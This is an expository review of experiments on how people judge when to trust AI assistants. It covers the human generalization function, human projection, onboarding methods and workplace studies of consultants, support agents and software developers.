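If she is right 90% of the time, she will agree with an equally good AI on 82% of questions, but with an AI that is right half the time on only 50%. She could therefore take frequent disagreement as a sign that something was wrong. But if she is right only half the time, she will agree with the AI on 50% of questions however good it is.

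By design, half of participants' initial answers to the first four questions were wrong, and the assistant agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, however accurate it was. So the experiments show that people who do no better than chance themselves learn nothing about an assistant's reliability from uncorrected answers. Someone who is good at the task may learn more, provided that she and the AI don't make the same mistakes. If they do, they will agree on wrong answers, and she will find the agreement reassuring.

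Some evidence suggests, however, that expertise offers little protection against persuasion. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate in it but no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Few of these students had advanced knowledge, and none were paid for being right, so specialists with something at stake could behave differently.

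### Forty corrected cases and forty uncorrected ones

Five conversations may be too few to learn much about an assistant. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave people 80 cases to work through with an assistant, on a task they already knew. The 58 participants played Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

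The players first labelled videos alone. They then labelled 40 with an AI assistant, seeing the right answer after each, and 40 more with the assistant but no corrections. The researchers simulated the assistant so that it was right on exactly 30 of the 40 videos in each set. For one group of players, its ten errors were split evenly between flowing and stalled vessels. For another, nine of the ten were stalled vessels that it labelled flowing, and for a third, nine were flowing vessels that it labelled stalled.

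In the third group, the assistant labelled 28 videos "stalled" and was wrong about nine of them. It labelled 12 "flowing" and was wrong about one. A player in this group only needed to learn to be more suspicious of the "stalled" label.

Few players seem to have learned this. When Inkpen and colleagues asked them at the end whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% said they did not or were unsure. Most players (62%) thought it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, whichever assistant they had worked with. Of the 33 players who answered this question and whose assistant was wrong more often on one kind, nine correctly identified which kind.

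The rule was short but unreliable, since the assistant was still right about two-thirds of the time when it said "stalled". Workers in the factory game also learned little when errors fell both inside and outside the rule. Unlike those workers, Stall Catchers players had to judge a difficult video each time, which left them less attention for studying the assistant.

The players rejected some of the assistant's bad advice, but apparently because they knew about blood vessels. The nine strongest players, who averaged 88% working alone, rejected 80% of its wrong recommendations, while the 16 weakest, who averaged 51% alone, rejected 36%. Players in general were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, and better at rejecting an assistant whose mistakes were mostly on flowing vessels.

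Domain expertise can partly make up for not knowing where an AI fails, but it saves no time because the player still has to study every video. The strongest players were right 88% of the time both with and without the assistant.

On a five-point scale, players rated the assistant's performance 2.45 after the set with corrections and 3.32 after the later set without them, although it made ten errors in each. All players did the sets in this order, so greater familiarity could account for some of the increase. But the increase is also consistent with trust that starts high and falls only when people see errors.

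### Teaching people where a model fails

If people are slow to discover a model's errors, someone else could find the pattern and teach it to them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this automatically. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants studied examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI did well or badly. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the participants who wrote accurate ones later performed better.

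The newer method has five steps:

1. Collect cases whose right answers are known, together with people's own answers and a record of when they chose to use the AI's.
2. Turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar images or texts close together.
3. Search for regions, or groups of neighbouring cases, where a simple rule ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would prevent the most errors.
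4. Have a language model describe each region in words.
5. Teach the descriptions and rules to the people who will use the AI.

The third step does more than map the AI's errors. For each region, the method calculates a gain:

gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule.

If the AI fails in a region but people already ignore it there, the gain from a lesson is zero. The gain is large where people trust the AI too much or too little. The method also limits how small or large a region may be, and can require most cases in it to point to the same rule.

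Describing a region takes several attempts. In an example from the paper, a region contains images of highways at night without any cars. The language model receives captions from inside and outside the region, and its first description is "highway during the night", plus some words about the weather. This leaves out the absence of cars, because captions rarely mention what isn't in an image. The algorithm then looks for counterexamples, such as a busy city street at night that resembles the description but lies outside the region. With these added, the language model describes the region as a clear, uncongested highway at night.

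For each region, a learner tries one case with the AI's answer available and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the region, the rule, figures for how well people and the AI do there, and more examples. At the end she repeats any lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with help from an AI that was right 78% of the time. Onboarding made the human-AI team 5.2% more accurate. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was right 69% of the time. Onboarding had no effect there, and showing people the recommendations without onboarding made them less accurate.

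Stringham and colleagues tried to explain the failure with the language model. They took subjects and skills in which particular models were known to be weak, tested whether automatic methods could rediscover them, and scored the resulting descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged 3.25 at best, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. A simpler approach, giving GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asking what they have in common, did better in most of the tests. The participants in the original trial may therefore have studied poor lessons.

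They may also have learned more than the trial could detect, because it measured only how many questions people got right. A person who knows that the AI is weak at statistics may still be unable to answer a statistics question. Stringham and colleagues used the same descriptions but asked 20 people to predict the AI's failures, and 18 of them improved.

However, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They answered the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and no control group took the test twice without the lesson, so practice may account for some of the gain.

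Which measure matters depends on whether the overseer can do the task. The doctor with the readmission model can work out any case herself, so she benefits even if she learns only which cases to check. An overseer who cannot do the task benefits from learning this only if a colleague can take those cases.

Both tests taught people about GPT-3.5-turbo. As the school mathematics results suggested, a newer model may give teachers less to work with.

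### Explaining how a system works

Much training for AI users explains how the technology works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of explanation with an AI writing assistant and found that it made users' oversight worse, although knowing how a language model produces text might be expected to help them guess where it will go wrong.

In one study, researchers asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a job cover letter with help from one. Half first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. Whenever a writer asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

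The second group scored higher on questions about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use. But their finished letters contained more language errors for their length, a moderate difference by the usual standards. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that this group had also accepted more of the faulty suggestions. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone were about the same for both groups.

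Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant made people overconfident in it. Alternatively, the second group may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said and less to how they were spelled. That group also had fewer native English speakers (42% versus 67%). The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but with 24 people in each group they could have missed a modest effect.

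The study is too small to show that explanations do harm, but it gives a reason to doubt that a course on how language models work will, by itself, make people better at checking them. The longer video taught people how the assistant produced its suggestions, but they needed to know which suggestions were likely to be faulty. In this study, they could have identified the faulty ones by reading carefully, since everyone noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes.

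### When the right answer comes late or never

When the model predicts that a patient will stay well, the doctor must wait until day 30 to count the prediction as correct, because the patient could return on any day before then. If she sees 2,000 patients a year, she will have decided about 160 more cases by that time. After an update, she would decide all of those cases using what she knew about the old model.

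Her own decisions also make the feedback harder to interpret. Suppose the model predicts that a patient will return, and she enrols him in the support programme. If he stays well, she cannot tell whether the model was wrong or the programme worked. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about advice on job applications and business decisions, where the outcome depends on much besides the advice.

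When an organisation wouldn't otherwise learn the right answers, it can pay experts to fully check a random sample of the AI's output. The sample has to be fairly large to show where the AI fails. Model A from the earlier example is wrong on 5% of patients, all of them younger, so a check of 100 cases will find about five errors, all in younger patients. But suppose the records contain 20 other features that each divide patients into two equal halves. The chance that five errors unrelated to a given feature all fall in the same half is 1 in 16, so on average at least one of the 20 will appear to explain the errors by coincidence. With 400 cases and about 20 errors, the chance for each feature falls to about 1 in 500,000.

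Real patterns are seldom this clean, so an audit in practice would need more cases. But one audit can serve every overseer in the organisation. The auditors can teach the pattern and correct misleading confidence scores before anyone sees them, so that overseers don't each have to learn that the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

Without an audit, an overseer who is good at the task can answer some cases before looking at the AI's answers and track how often the two disagree on each kind of case. If disagreement rose on elderly patients, the doctor would know to look more closely at them without waiting for anyone to be readmitted. She would have to keep doing this on cases where she trusts the model, which would take up some of the time she was supposed to save by trusting it.

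An audit's lessons go out of date when the model changes, and everyone who learned them may then make the same mistakes about where to trust the model.

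## What people infer from a few right or wrong answers

Most people ask a chatbot some questions and guess from the answers what else it can do, rather than auditing it before they start using it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function and set out to measure it.

### From one answer to the next question

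Suppose someone estimates the probability that a model f will answer a question x correctly. Before seeing any of its work, her estimate is b(x | f). She then sees how it does on another question, x′, and revises her estimate to b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that gives this revised estimate for any pair of questions. The difference between the two estimates is how much seeing the model's answer to x′ changed her belief about x.

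Her beliefs matter because they determine which questions she hands over. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions x. Here h(x | f) is the share of the delegated work that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In an ordinary benchmark, the tester fixes the questions in advance. Here the mix depends on what the user believes about the model, so a model can get better and still be right less often in use, because she now gives it questions it cannot answer.

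The researchers recruited people through Prolific and gave each of them 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that developers use to test language models. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks meant to be difficult for models. For each pair, the respondent estimated how likely a model was to get one question right, saw how it had done on the other, and estimated again.

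For most pairs picked at random, the second estimate was the same as the first. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, then asked about more of those. They ended up with 18,972 judgements.

People generalised in fairly regular ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simpler rule, which used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task, was correct 69% of the time.

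Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. BERT's training sample contained an unusually large number of changes, so the gap between these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves. Li and Steyvers's learning rule would predict the same gap for people who start out expecting right answers.

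### When a better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show how generalising can go wrong. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Students learn single-variable calculus first, so a person who knows multivariable calculus almost certainly knows single-variable calculus too. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem might therefore reasonably conclude that it can do all three kinds of mathematics.

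Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind, and hands over whatever she thinks the model can do:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% |

The second model can answer everything the first one can, but it is less accurate in use. It also gives her twice as many right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much a mistake costs. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, she does equally well with either model. In the factory game, a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, so she earns 400 cents with the first model and loses 800 with the second. If she had known to keep the single-variable questions for herself, the second model would have earned her 800 cents.

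The example also shows a limit of the compatibility score. The second model would score a perfect 1 as an update to the first, because it introduces no regressions. The lack of regressions protects a user who keeps her old mental model, but this user revises hers after an impressive answer and hands over questions she used to do herself.

#### The result at high stakes

To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. Let y be 1 if the model gets a question right and 0 if it does not, and let b be the chance that people give it. Each question then earns

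yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

which the researchers rescale so that a perfect score is 1. The first term rewards confidence in right answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The weight α reflects the cost of a mistake. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should delegate only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1, 80% at the factory game's rates, and 99% when α is 99.

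These are the scores for four of the eight models:

| Trust threshold | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4, the most capable, matched people's expectations best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Alpaca, one of the smallest, did the reverse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, which makes these models worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

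The scores support a weaker conclusion. At the 99% threshold, right answers hardly affect the score, so it is roughly people's average doubt about answers that turned out wrong. People gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whether they came from GPT-4 or Alpaca. The two models' scores differ by only 0.013, and that difference is based on 500 sampled pairs and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The score also never applies the threshold, although someone who required 99% confidence and had only 60% would delegate nothing to either model.

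People were no better at doubting GPT-4's mistakes than those of a far weaker model. The survey's design suggests why. Respondents did not know which model they were judging, so they had reason to trust GPT-4 more only when it got more of the first questions right. They then extended that trust to other questions, including the ones it got wrong.

Llama-2 (70B), for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic sum. It also kept track of one football player through a series of position swaps, then lost track of another in an almost identical question. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

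People may judge other people's abilities better than they judge a language model's. In a small additional test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that respondents' confidence predicted more accurately whether a human would answer correctly than whether a language model would.

### One ability or several

Part of the mistake in the calculus example is treating mathematics as a single ability. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied how far people do this with AI. They had 203 people on Mechanical Turk answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers picked AI systems that were about as accurate on each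 topic as the human partners.

Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, without reaching the true scores. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners.

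To find out what participants believed about separate topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as depending on a − d, where a is the test taker's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions. They fitted this to participants' estimates of their partners, so a was the ability a participant thought the partner had. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted later estimates better than a version with a single overall ability. People had therefore noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others.

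Participants expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after feedback, although the real differences between topics were about the same for both. After the first round, those with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, even mathematics and video games, where their first guesses had already been too low.

Impressions also carry over between kinds of work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the original report of the experiment with grammar, travel planning and images. Participants who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next expecting 3 to 4 points more. Within each task, people revised their beliefs at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes, so they were slow to correct a mistaken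 first impression.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that a rational user would judge an AI's competence afresh on each new task. This is too strict for real language models, since a model that does better than its competitors in one subject usually does better in other subjects too. This pattern helps users choose between models, but it is much less useful for predicting which questions the chosen model will get wrong.

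### Judging AI by what people find hard

When a teacher judges a new pupil from one answer, it matters how hard the question was. Suppose strong pupils get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 90% and 20% (the figures are invented). The teacher starts out thinking the pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. By Bayes' rule, this is what one answer should do to her estimate:

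| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 52% likely to be strong | 9% |
| Hard question | 75% | 33% |

We learn the most about a person's ability when they get a hard question right or an easy one wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people reason about AI in the same way, even when a question's difficulty for humans doesn't predict its difficulty for the AI. They call this human projection.

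One study used 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on easy and hard questions. The 911 people who predicted its performance overestimated it on the easiest questions, giving it around a 90% chance of answering correctly, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it around 65%.

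After seeing a single answer, people changed their expectations as a teacher would. A success on a question that 90% of people get wrong raised their expectations by about 13 points more than a success on one that 10% get wrong. A failure on the easier question lowered them by about 6 points more than a failure on the harder one.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether practice would correct this. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a question to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had been right. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both "blue" and "green" questions, while people succeeded 78% of the time on blue and 23% on green, so the best policy was to use people for blue and the AI for green. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral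 "black box".

Some of these errors could be due to bad luck, and the mistake meant only 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20. A participant who split the 30 blue questions evenly would see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by chance. But luck was the same in both groups, so the difference between them is good evidence that a humanlike presentation encouraged people to generalise from the AI's success on hard questions.

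Projection can also make people reject an AI that is worth using. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a parenting chatbot and report that parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. In a field experiment, they showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its mistakes. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy, while others were further off the subject. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

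#### Whether human difficulty is a bad guide

Mathematics questions for one version of ChatGPT are a narrow test. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as reformatting text. In almost every case, models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so an overseer would have been right to check those questions first.

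An overseer would have been wrong to skip the easy questions, because the models had hardly any range of difficulty in which they never failed. GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy and moderately hard science questions, but its gains over GPT-3.5-turbo came mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. This uneven performance is one form of what Dell'Acqua and colleagues call a jagged frontier.

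Older models often failed to give a usable answer to questions beyond their ability, which was a useful warning sign. Newer models tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the checkers often accepted wrong ones as correct. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which anyone can verify quickly.

The models in this work date from 2020 to 2023, and none used the step-by-step reasoning methods that came later. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found accuracy close to 100% on multiple-choice questions, with the remaining errors concentrated in topics such as probabilistic reasoning. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. In this field, an overseer would do well to expect errors on hard cases, but asking a second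 model for confirmation might not help.

People's reactions to failures on easy tasks may have changed too. In the diagram experiment that Anthis and colleagues published in April 2026, participants' bids hardly depended on which diagrams the tool got wrong. But failures on simple diagrams lowered their ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than failures on complex ones did. Projection may therefore affect what people believe without much affecting what they will pay.

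Anthis and colleagues propose separating two things that could matter to users: alignment, or whether a tool fails where they would expect, and clarity, or how certain they are about where it fails. A calculator is nothing like a person, but its abilities are so clear that people rely on it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, both error patterns followed the complexity of the drawing and were probably about equally easy to see, which may be why bids were similar. An overseer can manage an AI with strange weaknesses if she can tell what they are.

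### Do expectations adapt?

All these experiments might describe temporary behavior. People once had little experience of machines that could write essays but not count letters, and they may stop judging AI as they would a person as they get used to such machines. Vafa and colleagues say that the human generalization function may change as people come to understand language models better, and they recommend measuring it again over time.

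The diagram experiment offers some support. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already heard that AI fails at easy things. But Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and people who follow AI news may differ from others in many ways besides what they have learned.

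In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI were better at predicting its choices. Participants made economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. For every decision, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also tended to expect the model to choose as they had.

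These decisions have no right answers, so the result concerns the model's preferences more than its competence. In a study closer to ordinary use, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models to create an image, write a message and invent acronyms. Each participant first read a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

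Using the model made people's impressions more accurate, but did not close the gap that the description had created. The change in participants' impressions was predicted by whether the model had met their expectations and by how confident they had come to feel working with it, but not by the quality of what they produced. The description influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as it influenced everyone else.

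Neither experiment followed the same people for months, and with 54 people per description, Morabito and colleagues could have missed a modest effect of familiarity. Still, the two experiments make it doubtful that use alone will correct people's expectations, which is unsurprising if much of that use comes without feedback. None of the 2026 experiments repeats Vafa and colleagues' comparison by stakes, so it is unknown whether the most capable models still score worst when mistakes have very serious consequences.

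Better models could also make adaptation harder, because users see fewer mistakes to learn from. Someone who carefully checks 20 answers from a model that is right 98% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of finding no errors. If she finds none, she has good reason to trust the model in general but doesn't know which questions it gets wrong.

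## Consultants, support agents and software developers: three workplace experiments

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students, volunteers or online workers with little at stake. Professionals might judge an AI's output better, because they know their work and have reasons to care how it turns out. Three well-known studies measured the productivity of management consultants, customer-support agents and software developers who used AI for their own kind of work. None directly tested whether people knew which outputs would be wrong, so we have to infer that from how they worked and how well they did.

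### Consultants and the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts about 1% of applicants. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the results are still useful evidence of how skilled people treat a tool that is very good at some of their work and bad at the rest.

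Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents with an overview of how to prompt it. The results counted at work, because BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that affects bonuses.

About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well with simple prompts.

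The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Given the same material, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
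|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last one | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: how well argued (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 30% higher. On the brand case, AI lowered the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is closer to 23%.

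Senior BCG staff had designed both sets of tasks to be realistic and about equally complex. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore describe the limit of the AI's usefulness as a "jagged technological frontier". AI improves people's work on one side of the frontier and worsens it on the other, and tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides. The frontier differs slightly from an error boundary because it depends on the people as well as the model. GPT-4's wrong answer to the brand case would have done little harm if every consultant had spotted the error.

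AI made the consultants' recommendations more persuasive whether or not they were right. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored each recommendation for clarity and reasoning. By the paper's estimates, wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, and right ones written without it scored about 6. A manager choosing between the two by the quality of the argument would often have preferred the wrong one.

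#### Training in how to prompt

The overview slightly improved quality on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, people who had seen it finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone, but were right less often (60% against 70.6%). The accuracy gap is not conclusive, since one this large would arise about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect.

If the effect is real, it resembles Rismani and colleagues' finding that people who watched the longer video let more of a writing assistant's mistakes through. Advice on getting good answers from GPT-4 is useful when the model can do the task, but a consultant with the brand case needed to know to do most of the work herself.

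#### How often people meet the frontier

The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and revised it through several rounds of testing until GPT-4 did. The experiment therefore shows that capable, motivated people can accept an AI's wrong answer on a familiar kind of problem. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers decided how many consultants would face such a problem.

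Suppose AI lowers accuracy by 19 points on every task like the brand case and does no harm on anything else. If one task in 50 is like that, using AI adds about 0.4 wrong answers per 100 tasks, which most firms would accept in return for faster and better work. If one task in four is like that, it adds about five. The experiment's results are consistent with either frequency. The experiment also included only one task outside the frontier, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, so a different task might have produced a much larger or smaller fall in accuracy.

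No consultant received both kinds of task, so nobody had to decide which work to give GPT-4 and which to do themselves. Nobody learned the right answer and tried again, either. The experiment tested whether people would notice a plausible wrong answer the first time they saw one, which is harder than avoiding a failure they have seen before. Some consultants may also have doubted GPT-4's answer but decided that rereading the interview notes wasn't worth the time.

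### Support agents and the habits of the best performers

The consultants used GPT-4 for a single session. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed people who used an AI assistant in their jobs for months. Their data covered 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. The agents helped owners of small American businesses with problems such as payroll and lost passwords, in typed chats that lasted about 40 minutes.

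The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat live. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people ran the training sessions, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had just received the assistant with others still waiting for it. Managers chose who went first, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomised trial. The result held up in several checks, including one on the agents who got the tool in a small randomised pilot.

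Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

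#### Why novices gained most

Their explanation is based on how the developer trained the assistant. It used past chats labelled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them. Good agents do many things they would struggle to write down as rules, such as asking a few more questions before diagnosing the problem. A model trained on their chats can learn these habits and suggest them to everyone. New agents then get expert replies to copy, while experts get suggestions similar to what they would have written anyway.

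Two further results support this account. After the assistant arrived, weaker agents began to word their chats more like strong agents. Agents also kept some of their gains when the assistant broke down. In outages soon after they started using it, they handled chats hardly any faster than before they had it. By three months, they were clearly faster during outages than before they had the assistant, but this improvement appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people learned the job from the assistant.

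It is less clear whether the agents learned anything about the tool. They followed 38% of its suggestions on average, and the share rose over time. It rose as fast among the most skilled agents as among everyone else, although the suggestions were, if anything, making their chats slightly worse. If experience had taught these agents where they could do better than the assistant, we might expect them to have followed it less. They may have become choosier about which suggestions to follow, which an average cannot show, or they may have found it less tiring to accept a decent reply than to write a better one.

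Support agents also had less need to know the assistant's limits, because it made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. The consultants got no such signal from GPT-4.

#### When strong performers get worse

A more recent experiment shows that AI can make good workers perform worse even if they don't believe its mistakes. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Customer ratings improved on average, and weaker agents benefited most. But the top fifth of agents got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem.

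These agents used the assistant less than their colleagues, followed it less closely and were more sceptical about it, which suggests that their performance did not drop because they trusted bad advice. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that top agents who used the assistant spent more time away from each chat in its later stages and replied more slowly. The tool seems to have disrupted a routine that worked. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of overreliance unless someone has checked which outputs people accepted.

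Customers' opinions were also a poor guide to whether the agent had solved the problem. Across all agents, the assistant raised ratings but did not significantly change how many customers came back. An agent who judged the assistant's advice by whether customers seemed pleased would have learned little about whether the advice was right.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The third study is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who worked on large public software projects. On average they had contributed to their project for five years. The trial worked like this:

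1. A developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
2. For each one, she predicted how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether she could use AI for it.
4. She did the work, usually recording her screen, and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

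S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

with an adjustment for how hard each job looked beforehand. A negative S means that AI saved time. The right-hand column applies each figure to a job that takes an hour without AI:

| | S | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 min |
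| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured | +19% | 71 min |

AI slowed the developers down, but after weeks of work they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few participants, and METR gives a range of 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate was far off.

#### Why they didn't notice

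The developers could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time those jobs took. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

A likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI. A developer who fixes a bug in 71 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken her 60 without it, and fixing more bugs doesn't give her that comparison. She has to judge by how the work felt, and AI changed that. The screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting and reading the AI's output. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

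The experiment also gives some evidence of whether developers knew where AI would help. They were allowed to use AI but didn't have to, so a developer who could tell which jobs it would slow down could have done those by hand and been at least as fast on average as without AI. In the recordings the researchers examined, developers used AI on about 84% of the jobs where it was allowed.

That argument assumes the developers wanted to save time. They might have preferred easier work to faster work, or used AI more than usual because they were in a study about AI. Becker and colleagues checked the second possibility and found a similar slowdown among developers who said they had used AI normally.

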